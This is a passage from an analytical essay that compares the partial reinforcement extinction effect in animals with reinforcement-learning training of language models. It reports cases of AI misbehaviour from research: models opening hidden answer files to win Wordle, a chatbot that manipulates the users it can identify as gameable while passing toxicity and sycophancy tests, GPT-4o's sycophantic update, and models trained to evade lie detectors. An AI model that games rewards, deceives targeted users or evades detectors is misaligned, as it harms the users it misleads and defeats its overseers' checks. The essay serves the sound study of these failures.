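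Much of this advantage disappears in real groups because they are smaller. When only 5 per cent of answers earn a reward, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no rewarded answer. These groups produce no update, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that software usually skips them. Bay and Yearick calculate that, at this success rate, the average update from groups of eight is only 54 per cent of what the square-root formula predicts. In the example, this makes learning from the rarely rewarded lie 7.5 times slower than from the reliably rewarded one, compared with 4.4 times slower under the formula and ten times slower without the division.

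Equal-reward groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick estimated their frequency from a language model's recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. With groups of eight, 44 per cent of the problems would give no update on a typical attempt, and with groups of 64, 17 per cent would give none. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that in actual training with groups of eight, the hardest prompts produced a usable update on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts. When a hard prompt did produce an update, the division enlarged it by a factor about 17 per cent greater than for easy prompts, far too little to make up for having fewer updates.

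Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, regard the extra weight on questions with almost uniform rewards as a bias, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division. Bay and Yearick compared the two methods in a simulation with 6,000 separate one-weight policies. After 150 steps, the quarter that started with the lowest success rates reached an average of 99 per cent with GRPO and 88 per cent with Dr. GRPO. For a developer who wants a model to solve hard problems, this is an argument for keeping the division. But if an evaluator occasionally falls for a lie and rewards it, the division would also help the model learn to tell that lie.

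For a single prompt, the division changes the speed of learning but not its direction. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the older REINFORCE method increases the probability of a rewarded answer, while GRPO in effect increases the arcsine of that probability's square root. That quantity rises whenever the probability does, so both methods favour the same answers. The difference in speed matters more when many prompts call for conflicting changes to the same weights.

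The division also doesn't change which lie fades first. Suppose that GRPO, with large groups and the same step size of 0.1, retrains the two models that had trained for 1,000 steps, one that always gained from lying and one that gained one time in ten. If honesty is now always rewarded and lying never is, the first model takes about 189 steps to fall to lying half the time, and the second takes about 43. The reliable lie still lasts longer, but by a factor of 4.4 instead of 10.

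Small groups slow the removal of lies once lies are rare. If a model lies in 1 per cent of its answers, about 92 per cent of groups of eight contain only honest answers, and these groups do nothing to reduce lying further. A lie among seven honest answers gets an advantage of −2.65, but such groups are uncommon.

### The optimiser's effect on rare rewards

Training software usually passes a calculated update through an optimiser, which sets how far to move each weight. A widely used optimiser is *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014). For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients (the numbers that indicate which way to move the weight) and of their squares. Each step is proportional to the first average divided by the square root of the second.

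Suppose a weight receives a gradient of size *g* on a fraction *f* of steps and zero on the rest. The average gradient is *fg* and the average square is *fg*², so Adam's typical step is proportional to

*fg* / √(*fg*²) = √*f*.

A gradient that appears on one step in a hundred therefore moves the weight about a tenth as fast as one that appears on every step, rather than a hundredth. For the model that lies half the time, with no baseline, the rate of lying would initially grow about 3.2 times more slowly if lies were rewarded one time in ten than if they were always rewarded.

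The effect depends on the weight rarely receiving gradients between rewarded lies. In a language model, a single weight usually affects many kinds of output and receives gradients from all of them. Frequent gradients from other tasks then dominate the average square, and the rare lie loses most of its advantage.

### What one weight leaves out

Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For the one-weight policy, such a penalty replaces the reward gap *L* − *H* with

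(*L* − *H*) − *c*(*x* − *x*₀)

where *x*₀ is the starting weight and *c* is the strength of the penalty. Lying now stops increasing once the penalty balances the gap, so a low payoff can produce a permanently weaker habit. *DeepSeekMath* used a strength of 0.04. With that value and no division by the standard deviation, a model that starts with 1 per cent lies and gains from one lie in ten would level off at about 11 per cent. If every lie paid, it would end up lying almost always.

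GRPO's division weakens this protection because it enlarges the reward part of the update but not the penalty. In large groups, the learner would level off at telling the rarely rewarded lie about 98 per cent of the time instead of 11.

The penalty also makes lying less frequent when neither choice is rewarded. The gap is then 0, and the penalty pulls *x* back towards its starting value. For the model that began by lying half the time and reached 98.9 per cent, the initial pull is about 0.18, compared with a gap of 1 when honesty is always rewarded, so lying would decline much more slowly. It would also stop declining at its original level. Liu and colleagues note that developers who train models on reasoning problems with automatic checkers can drop the penalty, which would remove this source of extinction.

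With only two answers, any probability the lie loses goes to honesty. Real models also have more than two possible answers, and Mei and Osband (2026) show in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* that policy-gradient training can then be exponentially slow to leave a nearly certain wrong choice. Suppose a model almost always lies, and its alternatives are an honest answer that now pays well and a nonsensical one that pays even less than the lie. Whenever the model tries nonsense, training makes nonsense less likely, and most of the lost probability goes to the lie. This can also make the honest answer less likely at first.

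The largest omission in the one-weight policy is that a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. Training on one question changes the answers to others, so a lie can spread to questions where it was never rewarded. Shared weights can also help remove a lie, because rewards for honesty on similar questions may reduce lying on a question even if every answer to it earns 0. The one-weight policy can't show how far either effect would reach, and it can't represent a model that recognises from its input that the evaluator has changed. The argument that rules out a PREE here depends on the learner carrying only one number into extinction, so it does not apply to a learner that infers such changes.

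## Learners that infer when the rules have changed

The Rescorla-Wagner rule and the one-weight policy can't produce the partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE), because each carries only a single number from training into extinction. Models that do reproduce the effect usually also give the learner a way to judge whether the training conditions still hold. The learner takes longer to make that judgement if reward was only occasional during training.

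### How many failures it takes to be sure

Suppose a learner knows that a behaviour has paid with probability *p*, and considers two possibilities: reward continues as before, or it has stopped for good. If it has stopped, every attempt fails. If it continues, a run of *n* failures has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a learner that initially finds the two equally likely, the odds that reward has stopped are then

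1 / (1 − *p*)^*n* to 1.

Each failure doubles the odds that rewards have stopped if half the attempts were rewarded before, but multiplies them by only 1.11 if one in ten was. The table shows how many failures in a row bring the odds to at least 1,000 to 1, and how many rewards the old schedule would have delivered over that many attempts.

| Reward rate in training | Failures needed | Rewards expected in that time |
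|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 10% | 66 | 6.6 |
| 2% | 342 | 6.8 |

A learner that keeps acting until it reaches these odds persists longest after the schedule that rewarded it least often, because failures on that schedule are weak evidence that the rules have changed. This produces a partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE) without a difference in habit strength.

After continuous reward, one failure proves that reward has stopped only if the learner is certain that reward never fails. A learner that has seen 100 rewards in 100 attempts, and had no prior opinion about the rate, reaches odds of 102 to 1 that reward has stopped after one failure and about 5,250 to 1 after two. If the learner starts out thinking that a stop is a thousand times less likely than no change, the other three counts rise to 20, 132 and 684, but their order stays the same.

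Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, compared a more elaborate change detector with the pigeons studied by Gibbon and colleagues. The detector isn't given the old reward rate in advance. It searches its record for the point where the rate seems to have changed, and signals a change once the evidence passes a threshold. Gallistel simulated training at four reward probabilities from 75 to 10 per cent, followed by a long run without reward, and the detector reproduced the roughly proportional rise in trials to extinction. He describes the threshold as odds of 100 to 1 against no change, but by his formula chance alone would exceed it about one time in a hundred, which is a weaker standard.

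The results from pigeons support this kind of inference better than the results from mice reported by Sanderson and colleagues. When rates of food were equal, the mice's extinction did not depend on the share of trials that were rewarded.

### Keeping the old values

A change detector can signal that reward has stopped, but it doesn't determine what happens to the behaviour the learner had acquired. Redish, Jensen and colleagues (2007) addressed this in *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* with an agent that runs two processes. One is temporal-difference learning, a standard method that uses prediction errors to adjust the expected value of each action. The other sorts what the agent perceives into situations, each with its own set of values.

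Their agent shows a PREE when it tells situations apart partly by the time since its last reward. On a continuous schedule that time is always short, so the agent treats the first long stretch without reward as a new situation, where it has not yet learned to expect anything from responding. On a partial schedule, long gaps are part of the original situation, so the agent keeps using the values it learned there.

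The model also explains why an extinguished response can return quickly. An agent that moves to a new situation keeps its old values, so it can use them again as soon as it recognises the old situation. Redish and colleagues applied the idea to relapse in addiction and to problem gambling.

Gershman, Blei and Niv (2010), in *Context, Learning, and Extinction*, recast the sorting process as statistical inference about latent causes, which are unseen conditions that make certain events likely to occur together. A rat that has been shocked after seeing a light might infer one cause that makes both events likely. When the shocks stop, it might infer a second cause that makes lights likely but shocks unlikely. The review *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* points out that the learner can treat both causes as possible, for example by assigning a probability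 of 0.2 to the second and 0.8 to the first.

### Slow decline, weak return

A response can persist by fading slowly or by returning after it has faded, and this kind of inference can affect the two differently. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013) predicts that if partial reinforcement makes an animal treat training and extinction as one situation, the animal has to unlearn the original association, so its response should fade slowly but then be less likely to return. After continuous reinforcement, the response should fade quickly and return easily, because the old association is still there.

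The experiments in that paper tested the idea by changing extinction instead of training. Rats heard three tones, each ending in a shock. The next day they heard 24 more tones. One group received no shocks that day, a second received five at growing intervals, and a third received five at shrinking intervals. All three groups heard the last nine tones without shock.

Thirty days later, the group with growing intervals froze for 22 per cent of the tone, down from 30 per cent at the end of extinction. Freezing rose from 24 to 28 per cent in the group given ordinary extinction, without shocks, and from 27 to 34 in the group with shrinking intervals. The difference was larger in a second experiment, where the rats received two shocks without a tone after extinction. Freezing rose from 26 to 32 per cent after growing intervals, but from 13 to 54 after ordinary extinction and from 23 to 56 after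 shrinking intervals.

Extra shocks therefore reduced the return of fear only when they became rarer. Both groups that received shocks got the same number, so a model that tracks only the overall rate can't explain the result. The researchers concluded that their latent-cause theory would need to represent how reward probabilities change over time.

The theory's prediction about partial reinforcement in training has less support. In Cazares's weak-shock experiment, the mice shocked after half the tones were the most fearful in later tests. The theory predicts the opposite, though the groups were small. If a network learned as the theory describes, a lie might return less strongly after a gullible evaluator was replaced in stages than after it was replaced all at once, even if the lie took longer to fade.

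### Surprise relative to what is normal

Cochran and Cisler (2019), in *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning*, built a model that needs no record of past trials. The learner has several latent states, each with its own Rescorla-Wagner expectation. After every trial, it shifts its belief towards the states that predicted the outcome well, and each expectation changes in proportion to the learner's belief in that state. The learner also keeps a running estimate, σ, of how large its prediction errors usually are, and uses it to judge how surprising a new error is.

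With rewards of 1 or 0, a learner rewarded on half of trials expects about 0.5 and is off by about 0.5 every time, so σ settles near 0.5. An unrewarded trial is then as surprising as a rewarded one. The model creates a new state when accumulated surprise passes a threshold, but surprise builds no faster in the first trials of extinction than it did in training. The learner can therefore stay in its old state and slowly lower the reward it expects there.

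After continuous reward, the expectation is near 1 and σ is small. If σ is 0.1, the first missing reward produces an error about ten times the usual size. The learner then creates a new state, with an initial expectation of no reward because that is the outcome it just met. Responding drops sharply, but the old state's expectation barely changes.

Suppose instead that the learner already has a state that predicts no reward. If *E* is the error of the old state's prediction, each missing reward multiplies the odds in favour of the no-reward state by

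e^(*E*² / (2σ²)).

After training with reward half the time, this factor is about 1.65. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 would take 14 failures if *E* and σ stayed fixed and the learner ignored the chance of states switching between trials. The exact calculation gave 10. The results differ because the model uses a bell curve to approximate rewards that can only be 1 or 0.

Cochran and Cisler simulated two experiments and compared the results with data Jenkins published in 1962. Extinction was slower after partial than after continuous reinforcement. A smaller difference remained when a period of continuous reinforcement came between partial reinforcement and extinction. The second result is hard to explain with a simple discrimination account.

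Cochran and Cisler also ran five other models through both simulations. Only the one by Redish and colleagues showed slower extinction after partial reinforcement in either simulation. Two latent-cause models by Gershman and his collaborators did not, at the settings Cochran and Cisler used, and neither did the Rescorla-Wagner model. Inferring hidden causes is therefore not enough to produce the effect. It also matters what the learner treats as evidence for a new cause and how stable it assumes causes to be. Cochran and Cisler's own model has seven adjustable parameters and matches Jenkins's data only in the direction of the effect, so its success shows that such a mechanism could produce the PREE, not that animals use it.

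### An expectation of missing out

The network that Lowe and colleagues used to explain the conflicting results of Kruse and Overmier's rats and Svartdal's human participants adds an explicit expectation that reward will fail to appear, but it doesn't infer a change of state. For each signal, the network learns how large the reward is and, separately, how often it is missing. It never unlearns the size. Either expectation can then become a cue for a response, alongside the direct link from signal to response.

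In the simulation of the rat experiment, the expectation of missing out on food made the network more likely to press the lever on the partial schedule. When all food stopped, that expectation grew for both signals, so the network began pressing the same lever after the continuously rewarded signal too. Lowe and colleagues call the resulting quick fall in correct responses to that signal "a sort of counterfeit extinction".

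When the researchers removed the links from expectations to responses, the network became an ordinary actor-critic learner and the PREE reversed. The connection for the continuously rewarded signal had grown to about 1, and the connection for the partially rewarded signal to about 0.5, so the stronger connection took longer to fade. The earlier hand calculation could show a PREE in an actor-critic learner only because both models began extinction lying equally often.

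The full network produced the PREE only if it learned to expect missing rewards faster than it learned to link that expectation to a response. When it learned the link faster, the effect reversed. The simulation reproduces the order of the two curves but not their timing. Its extinction phase had four blocks of 10 trials, whereas the rats had four daily blocks of 32.

### Weights and context

A language model's weights contain no obvious counterpart to these ingredients, since they store no list of recent rewards and the model usually doesn't see its scores. After 99 failed lies in retraining, the model has no record to infer from that the hundredth will fail too. The failures can make the lie less likely only through the weight updates they cause.

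The optimiser keeps averages of recent gradients, and some methods store a baseline from earlier steps. Both can change the size of an update, but the model has no access to them when it writes an answer. A large network has many more weights than the one-weight policy, so two models that lie equally often might still unlearn at different speeds. That difference would have to come from how the weights produce the lie, since neither model keeps a record of how often lying was rewarded.

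A model can also use feedback that appears in its context, which is the text it can draw on while producing its next output. A coding agent can infer from a run of failed tests that a trick no longer works, even if its developers have frozen its weights.

Reinforcement learning can also shape how the model makes that inference. Suppose a trick works on one attempt in ten, and the model can see the results of its earlier attempts. If attempts carry little penalty, a policy that gives up after the first failure gets less reward than one that keeps trying, so training favours persistence after failure. If the trick worked every time in training, the model would have had no such failures to learn from. Training could then produce a PREE within a session, with the model applying a rule stored in its weights to the failures in its context. The one-weight policy can't show this effect because it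 has no input.

Whatever the model infers this way is lost when the context ends. If a model gives up a trick after twenty failures and then starts a new session without any record of them, it is as likely to try the trick as it was at the beginning. To make the change last, developers would have to retrain the weights or carry the record into later sessions.

### Ten games with the answer in a file

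Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, observed how cheating develops within a context. They gave language models text games and a simulated file system, and planted shortcuts in it so that software could record every use. In one experiment, the models played ten games of Wordle in a row with the full history of earlier games in their context. Opening a hidden file that contained the word they had to guess counted as a hack.

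Two of the five models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, never hacked in this set-up. The other three, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each played 20 of these ten-game runs and often needed several games to discover the file. Once a model had opened the file, it almost always hacked again in later games.

An average over all games would hide this pattern. In the researchers' wider benchmark, which used three-game runs, twelve models opened hidden solution files in 12.7 per cent of runs on average. An average that low can come from many runs in which the model never finds the shortcut and a few in which it uses the shortcut at every opportunity.

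Finding the file took exploration, but a model that remembered the file's location could win the next game with little effort. This explains the repeated hacking more simply than calling it "addictive", as Roth and colleagues do. They did not train the models between games, so the repetition happened within one context and is not evidence of a lasting change in the weights.

The experiment also had no extinction phase. The file held the correct answer in every game, so any model that opened it was in effect continuously reinforced. Testing for a PREE would require longer runs in which the file was always right for some models and right half the time for others, then became wrong for all of them. A model that drew the right inference would, by the odds calculation, abandon the reliable file after one or two wrong words, but might need about ten to abandon the unreliable one.

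## A chatbot trained on users of whom two percent can be manipulated

A chatbot can keep a habit it learned from user feedback after the conversation ends, because training on that feedback changes the model's weights. Developers collect the feedback at almost no cost through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, but some users give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter, mislead or harm them.

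In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns when only a few of its users reward manipulation. They called users gameable if a chatbot could get positive feedback from them by harmful means. This was an early experiment on a small model with simulated users, but it clearly shows what can happen to a language model when a behavior is rewarded only some of the time and cues signal when.

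### Learning from the best and worst conversations

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with about eight billion weights that had already been through safety training. It talked to simulated users in four settings:

- In therapy, users described a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft and wanted the chatbot to support what they were tempted to do.
- In booking, users asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool failed and they could not see the error.
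- In advice, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skip their medication, and later told the chatbot what they had done and how it felt.
- In politics, users asked for the chatbot's opinion in words that hinted at their own.

Another language model played each user and rated the answers from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers labelled the top-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They trained the chatbot on these examples with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes thumbs-up answers more likely and thumbs-down answers less likely. Unlike many methods, KTO doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. The updated chatbot held the next round of conversations, and the researchers repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

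When every user could be manipulated, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The chatbot encouraged a pharmacist with a gambling problem to take medication from work and sell it, and it told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family, with up to 27 billion weights, also became more harmful.

Ranking helps explain how a model that had behaved well could change this much. The top sixteenth of answers in each round always counts as a success, even if every answer is cautious. Training can therefore reinforce an answer that is slightly more indulgent than the others, and the next round starts from the updated model.

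The chatbot's instructions made lying about bookings easier to discover, because they stated that users couldn't see errors and wouldn't know about one unless the chatbot told them. The instructions also prohibited inventing ticket details, but the chatbot learned to do it anyway.

### Two kinds of user

In the therapy setting, the researchers then mixed gameable users with others who wanted sound advice. For example, they told the model that rated conversations about overspending either that the user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, as a gameable user would, or that the user wanted to hear that they shouldn't.

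The chatbot never saw these instructions, but it saw a profile of each user, presented as notes from earlier conversations. The profile gave the user's age, occupation, history, habits of thought and character traits. From their traits, gameable users seemed gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others seemed independent.

The gameable users consistently rewarded only support for the harmful act. As Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in the conference version of the paper, these users were not gullible in how they gave feedback. The traits mattered because the chatbot could use them to identify which kind of rater it was talking to.

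When the researchers reduced the share of manipulable users to 2 per cent, the chatbot still learned to manipulate them while treating the other 98 per cent appropriately. The effect showed little sign of weakening at the smallest shares.

They illustrated this with Mateo, an invented restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. The chatbot received the same message from him with two different user profiles. When the profile described him as receptive to feedback, the chatbot praised him for recognising the harm and asked about its causes. When the profile described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, it told him to yell more often and more intensely.

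For a chatbot trained on users of whom 10 per cent were gameable, the researchers reduced the cue to two character traits. When someone who had never tried methamphetamine asked whether to use it, the chatbot advised against it. When the researchers added the traits of a dependent, trusting user, it recommended the drug. Yet when they asked whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it said no. Someone who tested the chatbot without knowing the cue could easily have concluded that it was safe.

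Standard tests also failed to detect the problem. In one, the model completed each of 400 sentences 25 times. The average chance of at least one toxic completion was 12 per cent before training and 10 per cent after training on users of whom 2 per cent were gameable. Scores on two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, hardly changed.

### How much weight the rare users had

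Choosing only the best and worst conversations may have given the gameable users influence far out of proportion to their number. The size of this effect depends on whether the researchers ranked both kinds of user together, which they don't specify.

Suppose a round contains 1,600 conversations, 32 of them with gameable users, and ranking them all together yields 100 good examples and 100 bad ones. At first the chatbot gives everyone sound advice, which gameable users dislike, so all 32 of their conversations could be among the bad examples. Two per cent of users would then supply 32 per cent of the bad examples, each of which would make the chatbot less likely to give such users sound advice. Once the chatbot had learned to please them, they could supply up to 32 per cent of the good examples, although other satisfied users would compete for those places.

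If every user could be manipulated, such users would supply all the training examples. Reducing them to two percent of users, a fiftyfold drop, could cut their share of the examples only about threefold, to roughly a third.

If the researchers ranked the groups separately, gameable users would supply only 2 per cent of the examples. But the two most indulgent of those users' 32 conversations would still count as successes, so the chatbot would learn the same behaviour from fewer examples.

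### The same payoff rate with and without a cue

The users' profiles showed where manipulation would succeed. It worked almost every time with gameable users, so the chatbot was in effect on a continuous schedule with them and on a schedule that rewarded honesty with everyone else. A chatbot that manipulated everyone would have been on a very lean partial schedule, succeeding with only one user in fifty.

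Suppose, for simplicity, that an answer earns 1 if it pleases the user and 0 if it doesn't. Giving everyone honest advice earns 0.98 on average, and manipulating everyone earns 0.02. Manipulating only the gameable users and giving the rest honest advice earns 1, the highest possible average.

Now suppose that 2 per cent of users still reward manipulation but nothing distinguishes them, so the chatbot can no longer target them. The expected reward for honesty is 0.96 higher than for manipulation in every conversation, so training should make manipulation very rare. The share of users who reward manipulation is the same in both cases, but manipulation becomes a strong habit only when a cue identifies those users.

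In the earlier hand calculation, random intermittency produced a strong habit because honesty was never rewarded. Cued intermittency can produce one even if honesty is usually well rewarded, because the model can deceive when the cue is present and still be rewarded for honesty elsewhere.

Such a habit is also easy to overlook, because manipulating the gameable users raises average satisfaction from 98 to 100 per cent, which a developer might take for a small, welcome improvement.

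The PREE gives no particular reason to expect this kind of manipulation to persist, because it was rewarded almost every time the chatbot used it. If the comparison with animals holds at all, the closer match is a pigeon pecking under a colour that signals frequent food. Nevin found that this pecking was harder to disrupt.

### When the cue is less clear

The chatbot learned to target gameable users even when the cue was arbitrary. In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, with red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to manipulate users whose favourite colour was red faster than it had with users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful at first.

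The chatbot was worse at telling the two groups apart when it started with the same information about both and had to rely on their replies. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others. Because the groups were the same size, about 79 per cent of the harmful conversations were still with users who rewarded the behaviour.

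If 2 per cent of users were gameable and the error rates stayed the same, only about 7 per cent of the users the chatbot identified as gameable would actually be so. If a failed manipulation loses as much reward as a successful one gains, manipulation increases expected reward only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. With one gameable user for every 49 others, the chatbot would need a sign at least 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The profiles provided such a sign, but the conversations without profiles may not have. The researchers note that when the chatbot is uncertain, the expected reward from manipulation depends on the share of gameable users.

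The result at 2 per cent therefore shows that a rare payoff is enough when the cue is almost perfect. The faint cues that worked with half the users might not work with 2 per cent. Real people are also less consistent than these simulated users, so even a detailed profile might predict their feedback poorly.

Paid evaluators are usually harder to target than users because the model has no information about them. A trick then has to work on evaluators in general, and the model can't predict how they differ. But the task itself can still contain a cue to whether a trick will work, such as the length of a document.

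Williams and colleagues found that a model trained only in the advice setting, where every user was gameable, also consistently lied about bookings. Targeted manipulation might likewise spread to new topics while still affecting only certain users.

### Safety data and a judge

The researchers tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to add examples from existing safety datasets to each round of training. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. The examples did improve the model's test scores, with the chance of a toxic completion falling to 4 per cent. They came from other kinds of conversation, so they may have taught the model to behave well in those conversations without much effect on therapy.

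The researchers also used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations from training if the chatbot's behaviour seemed harmful. They tried giving it a general instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best.

In therapy and politics, the judge removed most of the seriously harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that the judge had accepted. In booking, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged users from booking at all. It told one user who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring. The judge often missed this kind of steering, even though the researchers had told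 it that hiding an error was deceptive.

Discarding a conversation stops the harmful answer from becoming more likely, but the answer becomes less likely only if the model is trained on it as a bad example.

In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll said that every technique the team tried had failed. The paper's results are less bleak because filtering reduced harm in some settings. Its more worrying finding is that the remaining manipulation could be harder to detect.

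### What happens when manipulation stops paying

None of the experiments tested extinction, which would have required taking a chatbot that had learned to manipulate gameable users, stopping the gameable feedback and measuring how fast the behaviour declined. The researchers used the safety data and the judge while users were still rewarding manipulation, so the results concern prevention.

Whether the deception persisted would probably depend on how the feedback stopped. If the same users began to reward honest advice, each conversation with them would push the chatbot towards honesty, but there would be few such conversations. In the one-weight policy, a lie that had always been rewarded took 1,248 steps to fall from 98.9 to 5 per cent of answers once honesty was rewarded instead. If only one conversation in fifty contained the cue and the others had no effect on the lie, the same decline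 would take 62,400 conversations.

If the gameable users disappeared from the training data, the chatbot's behaviour towards such users might not change at all. It would have no conversations in which manipulation failed, so the habit could remain until a similar user turned up after release. Good behaviour with other users might generalise to gameable ones, but the experiments did not measure that.

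An audience member at Carroll's talk asked whether developers could identify gameable users and exclude them from training. That might prevent the habit of deception from forming, but once it had formed, excluding those users would also remove the best opportunities to correct it. A developer would instead need to keep conversations with the same cue and reward honest answers in them.

Reacquisition is also a practical concern. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a paper on how users could exploit feedback training, developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of feedback, and a later batch could again contain gameable users.

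### OpenAI withdraws an update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this reward, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

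Changing the balance between rewards could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than an honest one, while user feedback scores it 0.2 higher. With equal weights, the flattering answer's total reward is 0.1 lower than the honest one's. Halving the main signal's weight makes it 0.05 higher, so training begins to favour flattery even though users like it no more than before.

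OpenAI's account supports the concern about user feedback but doesn't isolate the cause, because several changes happened at once. The company called its explanation an early assessment. It also found that users' stored memories worsened sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that they increased it broadly. The account describes a general shift towards agreeable answers, with no sign of the sharp division between users that Williams and colleagues produced.

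Before release, OpenAI's automated behaviour tests raised no serious concerns, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and decided to go ahead.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the problem quickly by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

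This remedy was quick, but it did not work by extinction. The new instructions could change the model's answers without changing its weights, and the rollback replaced those weights with older ones. OpenAI therefore didn't have to train the sycophancy away, and we can't tell from its account how long that would have taken. A rollback also requires a usable version from before the problem began, which a developer might not have if manipulation of a small group went unnoticed through several updates.

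## Lies that are caught only some of the time

The chatbot trained with a few manipulable users could predict from user profiles when manipulation would work. An evaluator may also miss some lies because of features of the lies themselves. A model can't choose its users, but it can vary its lies, so training can shift it towards the ones the evaluator misses.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained language models on preferences that favoured lies unless a lie detector flagged them, and varied the share of lies the detector caught. One training method produced models that lied in most of their replies, even at catch rates where lying should have earned less than honesty on average.

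### Two kinds of labeller and a detector

The dataset, DolusChat, contains about 65,000 invented exchanges. Each gives an AI assistant background facts, a user's question and two possible replies, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an internal log shows that an entertainment app recommended unsuitable content to under-age users, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

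The lie detector was a simple statistical classifier that used the network's internal values as it processed a reply. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5 per cent of the examples, with correct labels. It scored each reply and flagged those above an adjustable threshold as lies. Lowering the threshold caught more lies but also flagged more honest replies. To catch over 99 per cent of lies, the detector had to flag more than 10 per cent of honest replies.

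The set-up represents a developer who uses two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers don't recognise the lies and prefer them to the truth. Expensive labellers recognise and reject the lies, but see only what the detector flags. Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds with fixed rewards: 2 for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it caught.

They then used a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, to turn these rewards into choices between the two replies. The probability that a labeller prefers a reply with reward *A* to one with reward *B* is

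1 / (1 + e^(*B* − *A*)).

An uncaught lie therefore beats the truth 73 per cent of the time, and a caught lie beats it 12 per cent. The paper gives the second figure as about 5 per cent, which is the formula's result for a caught lie against an uncaught one. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a shorter account of the same experiments, gives 12 per cent. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), which used the same rewards with larger models, also gives 12 per cent.

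Cundy and Gleave mostly trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with about eight billion weights, and also tried versions with one and three billion. After a first round of training on the preferred replies, they used one of two methods:

- With GRPO, a reward model trained on the labellers' choices scored the language model's own replies in groups of eight.
- With Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), they adjusted the language model directly, making the preferred reply in each existing pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The model wrote no replies of its own during training.

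They used the detector only to produce the labels. After training, another language model, GPT-4o, judged how many replies to new prompts were deceptive. It agreed with human judgements 91 per cent of the time.

### Where lying should stop paying

Suppose the detector caught every lie with the same probability *t*, whatever the lie was. Lying would then earn, on average,

−1 × *t* + 2 × (1 − *t*) = 2 − 3*t*.

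The truth always earns 1, so lying would pay less than honesty once *t* exceeded one third.

The break-even point is slightly higher for a reward model that learns from choices. If the model could not distinguish caught lies from uncaught ones, it would learn from the overall share of pairs in which labellers prefer the lie, which is about 0.73 − 0.61*t*. That share falls below half when *t* reaches about 38 per cent. By either calculation, a detector that catches half of all lies should make honesty the better choice.

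The table compares these calculations with three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts.

| Method | Lies caught during labelling | Average reward for lying if catches were random | Pairs in which labellers prefer the lie | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |

Across all the GRPO models, deception dominated when the detector caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies, and could make up more than 85 per cent of replies. When the detector caught more than 80 per cent of lies, deception fell below 25 per cent of replies. The exact turning point is uncertain because the paper gives figures from about 60 to 75 per cent in different passages.

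With DPO, lying increased gradually as the catch rate fell, and stayed under 25 per cent of replies at realistic catch rates. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that lying never exceeded 65 per cent, even with the weakest detectors, and that DPO models lied on average about half as often as GRPO models.

### A partial schedule that becomes continuous

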